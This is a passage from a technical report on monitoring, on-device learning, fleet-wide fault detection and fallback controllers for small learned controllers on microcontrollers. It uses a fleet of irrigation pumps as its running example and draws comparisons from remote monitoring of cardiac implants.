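One remedy is to check one-minute averages, each of 6,000 readings. If the readings were independent, averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of 77, but with φ = 0.99 the factor is only five or six. The greater benefit is that the monitor makes only 1,440 checks a day, so a limit of one false alarm in six months allows a false-alarm rate of about four in a million checks. Averaging can delay an alarm by up to a minute, which doesn't matter for a worn bearing but is too long for a pipe about to burst. The pump therefore needs averages to detect drift and a fast check for physical limits. The limit check can require five high readings in a row, which takes 50 milliseconds and filters out electrical spikes that affect only one reading.

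Another remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and run CUSUM on the residual, the difference between the reading and its prediction. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) studies correlated data and draws on a long line of statistical work that includes this approach. The residuals are independent, but computing them doesn't add the information that correlated readings lack. With φ = 0.99, a slow drift that settles at one standard deviation of the readings moves the residual by only 0.07 of its own standard deviation. A detector tuned to that shift and to one false alarm in six months needs about a minute to detect it, which is still very fast for wear that develops over weeks.

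The company can also monitor how often alarms occur. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a detector for manipulated sensors. The detector keeps a running estimate of its own alarm rate, without storing any history, and compares it with the expected rate. If a pump normally gives nine alarms a day and now gives 90, the increase is better evidence of a problem than any single alarm.

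The same arithmetic applies to newer methods that estimate how uncertain a network is. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) adds small predictors that estimate a layer's activity from the layer before it, and treats a large mismatch as a warning. The method needs no labels and only one pass through the network, and typically takes 40 to 60 per cent less flash than two common alternatives. In tests on images and sound, it detected failures with an AUROC of about 0.9, which means that, given one wrong answer and one right one, it rates the wrong one as more uncertain about nine times out of ten. That is useful for ranking answers, but far too weak to trigger an alarm on a single pass at 100 Hz. A controller would have to feed the score into an average or a CUSUM, as with any other noisy measurement.

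None of these corrections accounts for the seasons. A correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring readings fades within a few seconds, whereas the water level in a well may fall slowly all summer and recover in winter. A detector with a fixed μ would flag this normal summer decline as drift. The company must either have records from a full year at many kinds of well or let each pump learn its own normal values.

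### Learning what is normal

In *TinyOL*, Ren, Anicic and Runkler (2021) attached a microcontroller board to a small USB fan, recorded five minutes of normal vibration, and trained an autoencoder on the recording. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, so vibrations unlike those in training should give a large reconstruction error. They installed the network on the board and put the board back on the fan as precisely as they could. The slight difference in position changed the errors so much that a fixed threshold would have raised too many false alarms.

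After the last layer was retrained on the board with 2,000 new samples, the errors again resembled those from the training phase. A pass with learning took 1,921 microseconds on average, compared with 1,748 without. The samples needed no labels, because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. For the same reason, whatever data the network receives during retraining becomes its standard for normal. If the fan had been tilted during those 2,000 samples, the monitor would probably have stopped reporting tilted fans.

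Ren and colleagues intended users to switch off learning once the results were good enough. A monitor that keeps learning may miss a slow fault. Suppose a failing bearing raises the motor current by 1 per cent a week, and the monitor compares the current with its average over roughly the past week. The difference never exceeds about 1 per cent, although after six months the current has risen by a quarter. The pump can avoid this by also comparing the current with a fixed mean and standard deviation from its first weeks, which take eight bytes to store.

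### Seventy attempts at on-device learning

On-device learning, in which the device trains all or part of its own model, is a young field. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on microcontrollers, most from after 2023, and sorts them by how conditions change once the device is in use.

In the single-change regime, conditions change once, at installation, and then stay the same. For example, a pump may be installed in a deeper well than any in the simulator, and its controller may adapt in the first week. Under concept drift, conditions keep changing, as when a pressure sensor ages, and what the controller learned earlier becomes less useful. In continual learning, the device must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. A pump controller that learns to supply drip hoses in spring must still be able to run the sprinklers in autumn.

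Most of the evidence concerns adapting to a single change, although a machine that runs unattended for years is more likely to face repeated change. Almost all the studies that use the smallest processors cover only a single change. Continual learning, which deals with repeated change, mostly needs multi-core chips that Pavan and colleagues describe as hard to program and not available as an off-the-shelf development kit.

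Labels are a problem in every regime. Papers that propose new methods generally assume that labelled data is available and usually test on standard image collections. Those that study drift often simulate it by adding artificial noise. The largest group of these papers covers ways to train a network with fewer resources, but Pavan and colleagues found no real application that used any of those techniques. In the applications that did work, developers had planned from the start how to get labels, for example from a second sensor or a few examples supplied by the user. Under concept drift, the only real application was sensor calibration, and no study in that regime reported how much energy the learning used. None of the surveyed applications is a learned controller, though one comes close.

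### A drone that retrains its vision

That application is a palm-sized drone that follows a person. In *Training on the Fly* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2024), a network with 304,000 weights estimates the person's position from a small grey image and passes the estimate to a conventional controller. The network often does badly in rooms unlike those in its training data, so the drone collects 512 images in the new room over about two minutes and retrains the network on them.

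Retraining all the weights takes about 2 MB of memory for a single image. Cereda and colleagues therefore also tried retraining only the final layer, which has 2.5 per cent of the weights. The drone runs the rest of the network once per image and stores the result, so the whole training set fits into about 1 MB. They measured five rounds of training on two generations of a low-power chip:

| Chip and setting | Time | Average power | Energy |
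|---|---|---|---|
| GAP8, most efficient | 18.9 s | 24.6 mW | 465 mJ |
| GAP8, fastest | 6.6 s | 101.5 mW | 665 mJ |
| GAP9, most efficient | 0.79 s | 18.7 mW | 14.7 mJ |
| GAP9, fastest | 0.51 s | 38.3 mW | 19.5 mJ |

The drone's battery lasts about seven minutes, so 14.7 mJ is roughly the energy it uses in a millisecond of flight. Computation is no longer the main obstacle, at least for a small part of a network.

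The correct answers used for training came mostly from the drone's own motion. If the person stands still and the drone moves half a metre to the left, the person's estimated position relative to the drone should move half a metre to the right. Training pushes the network towards estimates that fit this pattern. In test flights, the drone followed the person to the end in two of three attempts with the original network, with a mean horizontal error of 1.05 m. After the final layer had learned from the drone's own data, the drone completed all three flights with an error of 0.78 m. The improvement is large, but each version was tested in only three flights.

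The method can also fail badly. In some recordings the person walked about, but the training still relied on the assumption that they were standing still, and the network ended up giving the same output for every image. Cereda and colleagues solved this by having the person stand at a known position for 32 of the 512 images. This requires a cooperative person and someone who notices when the assumption no longer holds.

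Training the controller itself on the chip is less advanced. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, calls it an emerging approach, with training times of seconds for simple stabilisation tasks. Cereda and colleagues' overview of earlier work includes only one robot-control system, which learned from an external simulator and which they list as not tested in the field.

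### Updates that nobody has tested

The company's tests of a controller apply only to the weights it released. If a pump changes those weights, it immediately runs an untested function with its motor connected. Pavan and colleagues call this one of the field's basic constraints.

The device can do some testing itself. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) includes a configurable validation split, which holds back part of the data for testing the updated network. This can reveal that a training run has gone wrong. But if the pressure sensor reads low, the held-out data contains the same error, so the update passes. The test also can't cover situations missing from the data. After a wet spring, for example, the pump has no recent data on low water, which is where the faulty version fails.

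An update may also bring no benefit. In *Concept drift mitigation on resource-constrained IoT devices via self-learning*, Kargar, Zorbas and colleagues (2025) built an insect classifier for a pear orchard, where dust, rain and heat gradually changed the camera's images. They replaced the last step of a neural network with a simpler method that assigns each image to the nearer of two cluster centres, then moves that centre slightly towards the image. On an STM32H7 microcontroller, this used 608 KB of memory and took 565 milliseconds and 612 mJ per image, compared with 442 milliseconds and 499 mJ for the original network. Accuracy on the orchard images rose from 67 to 73 per cent. It was also 73 per cent when the centres stayed fixed, so the whole measured gain came from the new classifier, which the company could have installed and tested at the factory.

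Over longer periods, learning without labels can make a network much less accurate, because it trains on its own guesses and its mistakes reinforce one another. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on long series of distorted images, in which each kind of distortion gradually gave way to another. On the hardest series, a large vision model got 14.8 per cent right when it stayed fixed, but only 1.2 per cent with a common method of continuous adaptation, because it came to assign nearly all images to a few categories. These models are far larger than anything on a microcontroller, and the images were chosen to be difficult, but the outcome resembles that of the drone network that gave the same answer every time.

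The last objection is that learning makes records harder to keep and interpret. After six months, each of 10,000 pumps has a different controller. To reconstruct a decision from a log, an engineer needs the weights the pump had at that moment. Saving the pump's 3,000 one-byte weights every week takes 78 kB over six months. Together with the hourly summaries, that leaves too little of the 256 kB for even one 15-second capture. Pumps also become harder to compare, since two that behave differently may simply have learned different things.

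### Restricting what may change

Supporters of on-device learning have answers to these objections, and most of them involve letting the device change less.

One way to adapt a controller on the device is to limit how many parameters can change. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a quadrotor that uses a neural network to predict its own motion. In flight, only 100 parameters could change, about 1 per cent of the network's weights. When an extra load raised the quadrotor's mass by 35 per cent, adaptation improved position tracking by 21 per cent on a figure-of-eight course and 26 per cent on a circle. A snapshot of 100 parameters takes 400 bytes, so a pump could store weekly snapshots for about 25 weeks in 10 kB.

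The designer can also limit how large the parameters may become. Gao, Izumita and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification*, built a drone controller in which small networks learn to compensate for wind and unknown weight, 400 times a second on an STM32H750 chip. Here the tracking error does replace labels. For each axis of rotation, the weights W change at the rate

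dW/dt = γ(e_Ω + c·e_R)·h(x),

where e_R is the error in the drone's angle, e_Ω the error in its speed of rotation, h(x) the activity of the neurons, γ the learning rate and c a constant. If an update would take the weights outside a fixed range, the program projects them back into it. Gao and colleagues proved that under stated assumptions, including bounded disturbances, the errors shrink to a small remainder.

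That is much stronger support than a test on stored data, but it depends on the design. On a test stand in artificial wind, the drone oscillated when the neurons were too sparse, and the control diverged when they overlapped too much. Limiting the weights is therefore not enough to keep a machine safe. The proof also assumes the measured angle is correct, so it does not protect against a faulty sensor.

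Frozen checkpoints counter damage that builds up over time. The device keeps the tested weights in flash and restores them at intervals or when something looks wrong. Lim and colleagues found that restoring an adapting model's original weights at fixed intervals raised its accuracy on the hardest images from 1.2 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for a model that did not adapt. They raised the adapting model's accuracy further, to 24.5 per cent, by resetting it only when its answers became too concentrated on a few categories, and by starting with the layers nearest the output. For the pump, a checkpoint takes 3 kB and is clearly worth having. It limits how long a bad update lasts, though the pump can still burst a pipe before the next reset.

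The most convincing proposal is to keep the network fixed and adapt only the calibration of its sensors. Suppose the pump corrects its pressure reading with a scale factor and an offset, and can adjust each only within a narrow range, such as 0.3 bar either way for the offset. When the motor has stopped and the pipe has drained, the true pressure relative to the surrounding air is zero, so the pump can use its reading to correct the offset. A technician can bring a reference gauge to calibrate the scale factor. If a blocked pipe stayed under pressure, the pump would set the wrong offset, but the error could not exceed 0.3 bar, and the pump should raise an alarm if the offset reaches its limit.

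With only two numbers to vary, the company can test the consequences before the first pump leaves the factory. Trying 21 values of each gives 441 combinations to run through the simulator. With 100 free parameters, even two values of each would give about 10^30 combinations, too many to simulate. Calibration also has the best field evidence. Pavan and colleagues list one system that corrects a motion sensor for temperature changes. It runs on a processor inside the sensor, with 8 kB of memory, and draws about 1 mW. Another system they list corrects a pressure sensor using occasional reference measurements.

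Calibration can't help when the pump itself has changed, for example through a worn impeller. To handle such changes, the company could train a controller that adapts through its internal memory without changing its weights, as Eschmann and colleagues did with their drone policy. All pumps would then have the same weights, and the company could test how the controller adapts to simulated wear before release. The controller would adapt well only to the kinds of wear the engineers had simulated, so the pump would still need its monitor for the others.

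## Faults that show only across many devices

Even if a pump's monitor caught every pressure surge and never raised a false alarm, the company could still overlook a rare fault in the controller. The fault would not occur on most pumps between two visits, and it would occur only once on nearly all the others. A single surge in one log could come from the controller, a valve shut too fast or a stone in the pipe. Someone has to compare many pumps to see that the surges all happened with the same software version and when the well was low.

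### One pump and ten thousand

Take a fault that strikes at random once per 100,000 operating hours, on pumps that run day and night. In the 4,380 hours between visits, the expected number of faults on one pump is 0.0438, so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.0438) ≈ 4.3 per cent.

The fleet of 10,000 pumps accumulates 10,000 operating hours every hour, so it has a fault every ten hours on average, or 2.4 a day.

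A clean record on one pump is also weak evidence. After n hours without a fault, the company can be 95 per cent sure only that the fault rate is below about 3/n per hour, because at that rate the chance of seeing no fault is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. Six clean months on one pump rule out faults that occur more often than once in 1,460 hours. Ruling out a rate of one fault per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 clean hours, which is 34 years on one pump or 30 hours across the whole fleet.

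### How long the company waits

One case may be an accident, but ten cases with the same version and low water are a pattern. If every pump could report faults immediately, the company would have ten cases in about 100 hours, or just over four days.

Without a connection it has to wait for the logs. Suppose that the fault becomes possible on all pumps on the same day, for example because a dry summer lowers the wells to a level that the network handles badly. Let N be the number of pumps, T the 182.5 days between visits, and λ the fault rate of 0.00024 per pump per day. Technicians visit N/T pumps a day, about 55. A pump they visit on day s has had s days in which to fail, so its log contains a fault with a probability of about λs. Adding up all visits until day t gives the expected number of cases in the logs:

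C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (N/T) λs ds = Nλt² / (2T) ≈ 0.0066 t².

C, the average number of faults the technicians have found, reaches 1 on day 12, though there is a 37 per cent chance that they have found none by then. It reaches 10 on day 39, when the fleet has had about 94 faults and the company knows of ten on average.

These dates hold only if the logs survive. If the fault destroys half of them, the dates move to day 17 and day 55. Visiting every three months instead of six doubles the technicians' work but brings the tenth case forward only from day 39 to day 28, because the waiting time grows with the square root of T.

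If the fault instead arrives with an update, the first logs come back after six months, when the fleet has already had about 219 faults. A connected company would do far better, though not as well as with a fault that appears on every pump at once, because the number of pumps with the new version grows by only 55 a day. The same formula happens to give the connected company's wait.

| How the fault arrives | How the company learns of it | First case | Tenth case |
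|---|---|---|---|
| On all pumps at once | Immediate message | 10 hours | Day 4 |
| On all pumps at once | Logs at visits | Day 12 | Day 39 |
| With an update at each visit | Immediate message | Day 12 | Day 39 |
| With an update at each visit | Logs at visits | Day 183 | Day 187 |

On day 39 only about 2,100 pumps have the faulty version, so a connected company can still keep it off the rest.

The fault's 2.4 cases a day also have to stand out from the fleet's 55 or so daily false alarms. If the company received only a daily count, the extra alarms would take 86 days to exceed three standard deviations of the background (2.4d = 3√(55d), where d is the number of days). To find the pattern sooner, the company needs some detail about each alarm, such as the software version or the water level.

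### Two days or thirty-six

The best measurement of how much a connection helps comes from cardiology. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and shocks the heart when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Without a connection, its records stay inside the patient between clinic visits, much as the pump's log stays in the field. The TRUST trial tested an alternative, which its principal investigator describes in *Automatic Remote Monitoring of Implantable Cardiac Devices in Heart Failure* (Varma, 2010). A low-power transmitter in the implant sends data daily to a bedside unit, which forwards them to a service centre, and the doctor reads them on a website. The system sends urgent events immediately.

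The investigators randomly assigned 908 patients to this home monitoring and 431 to clinic visits only. Both groups had checks every three months for 15 months, but the monitored patients had the middle three online and came in for those only if necessary. Doctors evaluated arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) after a median of less than two days in the monitored group and 36 days in the clinic-only group. Monitoring also cut hospital evaluations by 45 per cent without increasing deaths, strokes or repeat operations.

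The 36 days are roughly what you would expect from the visit schedule. When visits are three months apart, an event at a random moment happens on average about 45 days before the next one, and patients with symptoms come in sooner. For a pump with visits every six months, the average would be about 91 days.

A companion analysis covered faults in the implants and their leads, the wires to the heart. The 908 monitored patients had 43 alerts for such faults, and in 42 per cent of cases the patient had felt nothing. Doctors saw 22 of the 43 alerts within a day, and how soon they saw one depended partly on how often the implant sent it. For faults such as an abnormal lead resistance, the implant repeated the alert daily, and doctors evaluated it after 1.1 days on average. When a full-strength shock had failed to work, the implant sent only one message. The average delay for these alerts was 5.6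 days and the longest was 39, and four events were discovered only at a clinic visit.

Biotronik, which makes the monitoring system, sponsored the trial, and Varma was a consultant to the company, MDedge notes. Other trials had similar results. The review *Contemporary Advances in Cardiac Remote Monitoring* reports that the time from event to clinical decision fell from 22 days to 4.6 in the CONNECT study. It also cites records from more than 11,000 patients, in which monitored events occurred 26 days after the last visit. Without remote monitoring, a clinic that saw patients every six months would not have reviewed such an event for another 154 days. A pump fault that starts with an update at a visit would likewise go unreviewed until the next visit.

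The newest trial concerns loop recorders, small implants that only record the heartbeat. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* (Fitzgerald, May and colleagues, 2026) assigned 50 patients to remote monitoring and 50 to visits after six weeks, six months and a year. The median time from event to diagnosis was zero days with remote monitoring and 40 days without it. Only 12 patients had a significant arrhythmia, so these figures are based on few events, and the 40 days mostly reflect the wait for the six-week visit.

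Earlier notice has not clearly saved lives. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* pools eight randomised trials with 6,329 patients and finds a risk ratio for death of 0.90 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.10), which is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. *Heart rhythm management optimisation of pacemaker recipients using remote monitoring* uses a non-randomised registry and reports no significant difference in the time from implantation to the first detected arrhythmia, with a median of 2.5 years with monitoring and 2.8 without. This is a poor test of whether monitoring gives earlier notice, because a gain of some weeks is hard to detect over a span of years.

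The timetable effect should carry over to learned controllers, since it depends on when somebody reads the data and little on what the device does. The lesson about repeating an alert should carry over too. The size of the benefit is less certain. An ICD looks for events that cardiologists had already defined, and a doctor can judge the heart trace that comes with the alert. Nobody has a comparable list of events for a learned controller, and TRUST could only time events that the implants were able to detect. A flaw in some Abbott pacemakers could let in moisture, drain the battery and suddenly stop the pacing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first recommended monitoring them remotely, but TechTarget describes a case report in which monitoring fell short in detecting the defect.

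### A fault that three hospitals could see

TRUST measured response times for events in individual patients. Recognising a defect in a whole product is a different task, as happened with the Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator lead made by Medtronic. In records from three clinical centres, 84 of 1,035 Fidelis leads failed, compared with 23 of 1,675 leads of another model. Leads of every model sometimes break, so a doctor who replaced one Fidelis lead had little reason to suspect the design.

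Those three centres produced the warning 36 months after the lead's approval. In *Enhancing Public Health Through Timely Detection*, Gressler, Marinac-Dabic and colleagues simulated continuous software analysis of a national registry of more than 900 hospitals. The software could have alerted the FDA and Medtronic within 11 months, or after about 700 days under the most cautious assumptions. The researchers knew which product and which failure to look for, so the simulation probably overstates how well the method would work, but it does show how much the number of devices matters. The registry didn't need the devices to have radios, and a pump company can likewise pool the logs its technicians bring back, provided that somebody compares them by version.

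### The devices that come back

Many manufacturers learn about failures from returned devices. Medtronic's *Method for Estimating Lead Performance* explains why the company doesn't estimate lead survival this way. Surgeons remove and return only a small fraction of leads, these may not be typical, and removal can damage a lead so badly that nobody can find the original fault. Some manufacturers also count complaints about leads that stayed in the body, but not everyone complains.

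Biotronik's *Product Performance Report* (2026) counts a pacemaker or ICD as malfunctioning only if the company has received and analysed the device. The international standard for such reports allows a correction for unreported malfunctions, but Biotronik leaves it out because no systematic data exist to calculate it.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 pumps have failed, and that farmers send back 30 per cent of the failed pumps and 1 per cent of the working ones. The company receives 60 failed pumps and 98 working ones, so 38 per cent of the returns have failed. Dividing the 60 by the whole fleet gives 0.6 per cent. The true failure rate is 2 per cent, but the company can't work that out without knowing how likely farmers are to return failed pumps and working ones.

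The solution is to follow a group of devices whether or not anything goes wrong. NEJM Clinician reports on a German centre that checked 990 ICD patients every three months and found that 148 (15 per cent) needed surgery for a failed lead. Its summary contrasts this with manufacturers' generally low figures. Medtronic's registry has followed more than 131,000 leads, with contact at least once a year.

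These faults are easier to find when the devices are connected. For its Fidelis defibrillator lead, Medtronic combined data sent over its network with data from returned leads and built a failure curve from 21,500 leads at 1,006 centres. After five years, 90.9 per cent were free of fractures. Six French centres with 986 Fidelis leads reported 79.3 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Medtronic counted only fractures of one model, but the gap suggests that results from a large sample can still differ from what particular users experience.

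The pump company is better placed than implant makers to find these faults, because its technicians visit every pump twice a year, including the working ones. They miss only the pumps that farmers have scrapped or replaced, which will include some of the worst failures.

### When a device is silent

A pump that nobody has heard from may be healthy, broken or switched off for the winter. A connection doesn't fully remove this ambiguity. *Automatic remote monitoring utilizing daily transmissions* (Varma, 2017) found that the service in the TRUST trial received daily messages on 87 per cent of possible days, so it received none on about one day in eight. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* reports that only 142 of 172 patients enrolled in remote monitoring installed the equipment at home and transmitted regularly.

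Devices can also go silent for several days in a row. In another trial of heart implants, messages stopped for more than three days 2.3 times per patient per year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 pumps would have 63 new interruptions a day, and technicians can visit only 55 pumps a day, so the company could not treat each interruption as a failure.

### Twelve bytes a day

The pump doesn't need a permanent connection to shorten the wait. One short message a day could carry most of what the company needs for comparing versions:

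| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Message number | 2 | Reveals lost messages |
| Software version | 2 | Lets the company compare versions |
| Hours run | 2 | Turns counts into rates, and separates disuse from a failed radio |
| Fallback count | 2 | Counts the times the pump switched itself from the network to a simpler controller or a stop |
| Restart count | 1 | Points to power or processor trouble |
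| Drift score | 1 | Shows how far readings have moved from normal |
| Highest pressure | 1 | Catches surges that did not cause a fallback |
| Status flags | 1 | Reports failed self-tests |

The whole fleet would send 120 kB a day. The counts should run from the installation of the current version rather than reset each morning. A lost message then only delays the warning by a day, because every later message repeats it. This repetition was decisive in the TRUST alerts. If a fault struck all pumps at once, daily messages would bring the company ten cases in about five days. The company could use the messages to choose which pumps to visit first, then retrieve the detailed capture from their flash memory to investigate the fault.

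Szydlo and Nagy (2023), in *Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape*, propose something similar using LwM2M, a standard protocol for managing small devices. They define standard fields for the model's name and version and for detected anomalies. Another field holds the sensor data with the highest anomaly score in a period such as a day, so the device doesn't have to stream everything. They demonstrate this on a small cellular device that recognises three patterns of movement. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but not how well a fleet would detect faults.

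NB-IoT and LTE-M are low-power networks that use mobile masts, so they would not work on farms without mobile coverage. LoRaWAN radio modules are cheaper and use less power, but the network needs its own gateways. A gateway on the farmhouse roof could collect messages from the fields and pass them on over the house's internet connection.

Where there is no gateway, a phone can carry the message. A technician's phone could pick it up over Bluetooth on the drive to another job and forward it once the phone had coverage. If technicians passed within range of each pump once a month, the formula with T = 30 gives day 5 for the first case and day 16 for the tenth. Farmers' phones could collect messages more often, but the company would hear mainly from farmers who like using apps. In a study of 39,158 new ICD patients, about a quarter of those who received monitoring equipment never activated it.

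### Reasons to stay offline

The strongest objection to letting the pumps accept commands by radio is security. Being offline makes the pumps hard for the maker to reach, but it also means that an attacker has to visit each one to tamper with it. With radio commands, a single mistake in the receiving software may expose all 10,000.

The pump only has to send its daily message, so the company could build it with a transmitter and no receiver, and then nobody could use the link to change the controller. Someone could still forge messages, but a four-byte authentication code, with a different key in each pump, would give each attempt about a one in four billion chance of success. The message number would make it possible to detect a copied old message. Without a receiver, the pump cannot confirm that anyone received its warning, so it must keep repeating it.

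Privacy is a smaller problem. Hours run and highest pressure reveal when a farmer irrigates and roughly how much, which may interest a neighbour or a water authority. The company could add noise by having each pump report whether it has had a fault, but give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. It can correct the total for this, but with 10,000 pumps the corrected total has a standard error of about 87. The company could still detect the roughly 430 pumps affected after six months, but not the ten cases of the first four days, and it could no longer tell which pumps to visit. Encrypting the message and leaving out the pressure would be more sensible.

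Energy use matters little on a pump with mains power. On a battery, sending a daily message takes little energy, but listening constantly takes a lot. Suppose the radio draws 0.15 watts for two seconds to send the message. That is 0.3 joules a day, or about 110 a year, while an AA battery holds roughly 10,000. A receiver that draws 0.03 watts around the clock would empty the same battery in four days. LwM2M therefore has a mode for devices that sleep most of the time. In TRUST, daily transmission did not shorten the battery life of ICDs. Varma found battery longevity 12 per cent greater after 15 months with home monitoring than with clinic visits only. But an ICD sends only as far as the bedside, while a pump may have to reach a gateway several kilometres away.

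The equipment and the people who read the messages also cost money. Fitzgerald and colleagues calculated a cost of A$2,253 per patient with monitoring and A$1,090 without. The whole difference came from a transmitter priced at A$1,450. One device in their trial sent 1,941 transmissions in about a year.

For a small fleet, a connection may not be worth the expense. With 100 pumps instead of 10,000, the same fault occurs once every 42 days. A connected company would need about 417 days to collect ten cases, and one that relies on six-monthly visits would need about 508, or three months longer.

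## Switching to a backup controller or a safe state

In a fallback, the device switches itself from the learned controller to a simpler controller or to a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. Only the pump can react in time to prevent a burst pipe, because the pressure that causes the burst builds up in a fraction of a second, while a daily message could take up to a day to reach the company.

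Rollback returns a device to an earlier version of its software. An earlier version has to exist, somebody at the company has to decide that the new one is faulty, and somebody has to install the old one. Fallback needs no earlier version, and it needs no decision from the company after the pump leaves the factory, because the engineers have already chosen the trigger and the backup. After a fallback, the faulty version stays in flash memory, and the pump may return to it a minute later.

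The pump can always stop its motor, but a farmer whose crops need water would prefer a backup controller, such as one that runs the motor at a constant reduced speed. The company can build in both, so that the pump slows down first and stops only if slowing down doesn't help. Drift alarms can also trigger a fallback, but they are too slow when a pipe is about to burst.

### A timer that resets the chip

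The simplest trigger is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that runs down independently of the program and resets the chip if it reaches zero. The program has to keep restarting the counter to prevent a reset. On the pump, each pass through the control loop takes 10 milliseconds, so the engineers might set the counter to 30 milliseconds and restart it at the end of each pass. If the program gets stuck waiting for a sensor with a loose cable, the chip resets 30 milliseconds after the last completed pass. The motor's drive electronics should also stop the motor when commands stop arriving, or the motor will keep running at its last speed while the chip restarts.

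The program has to restart the watchdog counter only after the control loop finishes its work. If a separate routine restarts the counter and keeps running while the control loop hangs, the watchdog never fires. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a stricter arrangement for a single processor. Each critical task records when it finished, and a monitoring task restarts the watchdog only if the latest record is recent enough. If the monitoring task itself hangs, the counter also runs out. After a reset, the processor reloads all its software from read-only memory.

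Their design also handles a learned controller that responds too late. In every pass, the backup computes its command first and puts it in the output buffer. The learned controller runs next, and its command replaces the backup's only if it passes a final safety check. If the learned controller takes too long, the backup's command is already in the buffer.

A watchdog can't detect a bad command. The faulty version of the pump's network takes as long to run as the old one because it multiplies the same number of weights, so it still restarts the watchdog's counter on time while running the motor too fast. To catch this fault, the pump has to check the command's effect on the water.

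### Switching while the backup can still help

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified backup, and a decision module chooses between them. Engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and for safely updating control software while a machine runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

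Abdi and colleagues call a state admissible if it breaks no safety condition, and recoverable if the backup can take over from it and keep every later state admissible. The learned controller may act only while the system is in a recoverable state. If a pump's pipes can take 8 bar, the pump is in an admissible state at 7.9 bar, but that state is not recoverable if the pressure is rising too fast for any backup to keep it from passing 8.

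*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point: take the fastest rate at which the state can change, multiply it by the time step, and keep that much distance from the edge of the recoverable set. For the pump, let p_max be the 8 bar limit, r the fastest possible rise in pressure, 20 bar per second, t_b the 50 milliseconds that the backup needs to take effect, and Δt the control period of 10 milliseconds. Then

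p_switch = p_max − r(t_b + Δt) = 8 − 20 × (0.05 + 0.01) = 6.8 bar.

In the worst case, a reading is just below 6.8 bar, so the pump does not switch to the backup controller. By the next reading the pressure is 7.0 bar, and the pump switches. The pressure rises by one more bar before the backup takes effect, reaching the limit of 8.0 bar.

Every delay or error lowers the switching threshold. If the pump waits for five high readings in a row, the 10 milliseconds become 50 and the threshold drops to 6.0 bar. If the pressure sensor may also read 0.5 bar too low, the threshold drops further, to 5.5. A backup that takes effect in 20 milliseconds instead of 50 would raise the original 6.8 bar to 7.4. These differences matter little for a pump that normally runs at 3 bar, but one that feeds sprinklers at 6 bar would keep switching to its backup unnecessarily.

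The calculation holds only if the pressure rises no faster than 20 bar per second. A valve that slams shut can send a pressure wave through the pipe that raises the pressure much faster, and no software switch will be in time. The pipe needs a mechanical relief valve for such cases.

### Several quantities at once

Most machines need more than one number to describe their state. Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a pendulum that a motor balances upright, using the angles and speeds of the pendulum and of the arm that carries it. They collected the four values in a vector x and estimated the recoverable states as those for which

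xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a 4 × 4 table of numbers that they computed beforehand from a model of the pendulum and its backup. The result is close to 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and approaches 1 as it nears the edge of what the backup can rescue. The learned controller was a network with 769 weights and biases. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the decision module switched to the backup, and the backup brought it upright again.

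The decision module returned control to the network only when the value had fallen below 0.1. With one threshold for both directions, the system might have switched back and forth constantly. The pump needs a similar gap between thresholds, for example switching to the backup at 6.8 bar and returning to the network below 4 bar. It should also stay with the backup after three returns in a day. If the well stays low, the faulty network will cause the same surge each time it gets control back, and at one surge a minute the pump would switch to the backup 1,440 times a day.

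Nesti and colleagues ran the network under Linux on a much larger chip than a microcontroller. But their check took less than 0.4 microseconds, and the pump's processor could also easily handle its 20 or so multiplications. Strictly, the module should predict the next state before it lets a command through, because one very bad command could put the pendulum in a state from which it can't be recovered. They skipped this step to save time, and because their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests.

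A cautiously small estimate of the recoverable set makes the system switch to the backup earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced these early switches by computing recoverable sets for several backups and conditions in advance and letting a wheeled robot select among them as it drove. Selection took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, and the method protected a learned controller on the real robot. They also considered safety filters, which leave the learned controller running and change each unsafe command as little as possible. For many machines, a filter has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every control period, and near a limit it can switch on and off so rapidly that it wears out the motor. Simplex with a fixed threshold avoids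 both problems, so it suits a small chip better.

The backup can be far less capable than the network because it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The pump's backup can water the field unevenly and waste electricity as long as the pressure stays below 8 bar.

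The backup does have to run, though, and if it shares a chip with the decision module and the neural network, an operating system crash can stop all three. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the backup and the decision module on separate hardware. A second microcontroller would be enough for the pump.

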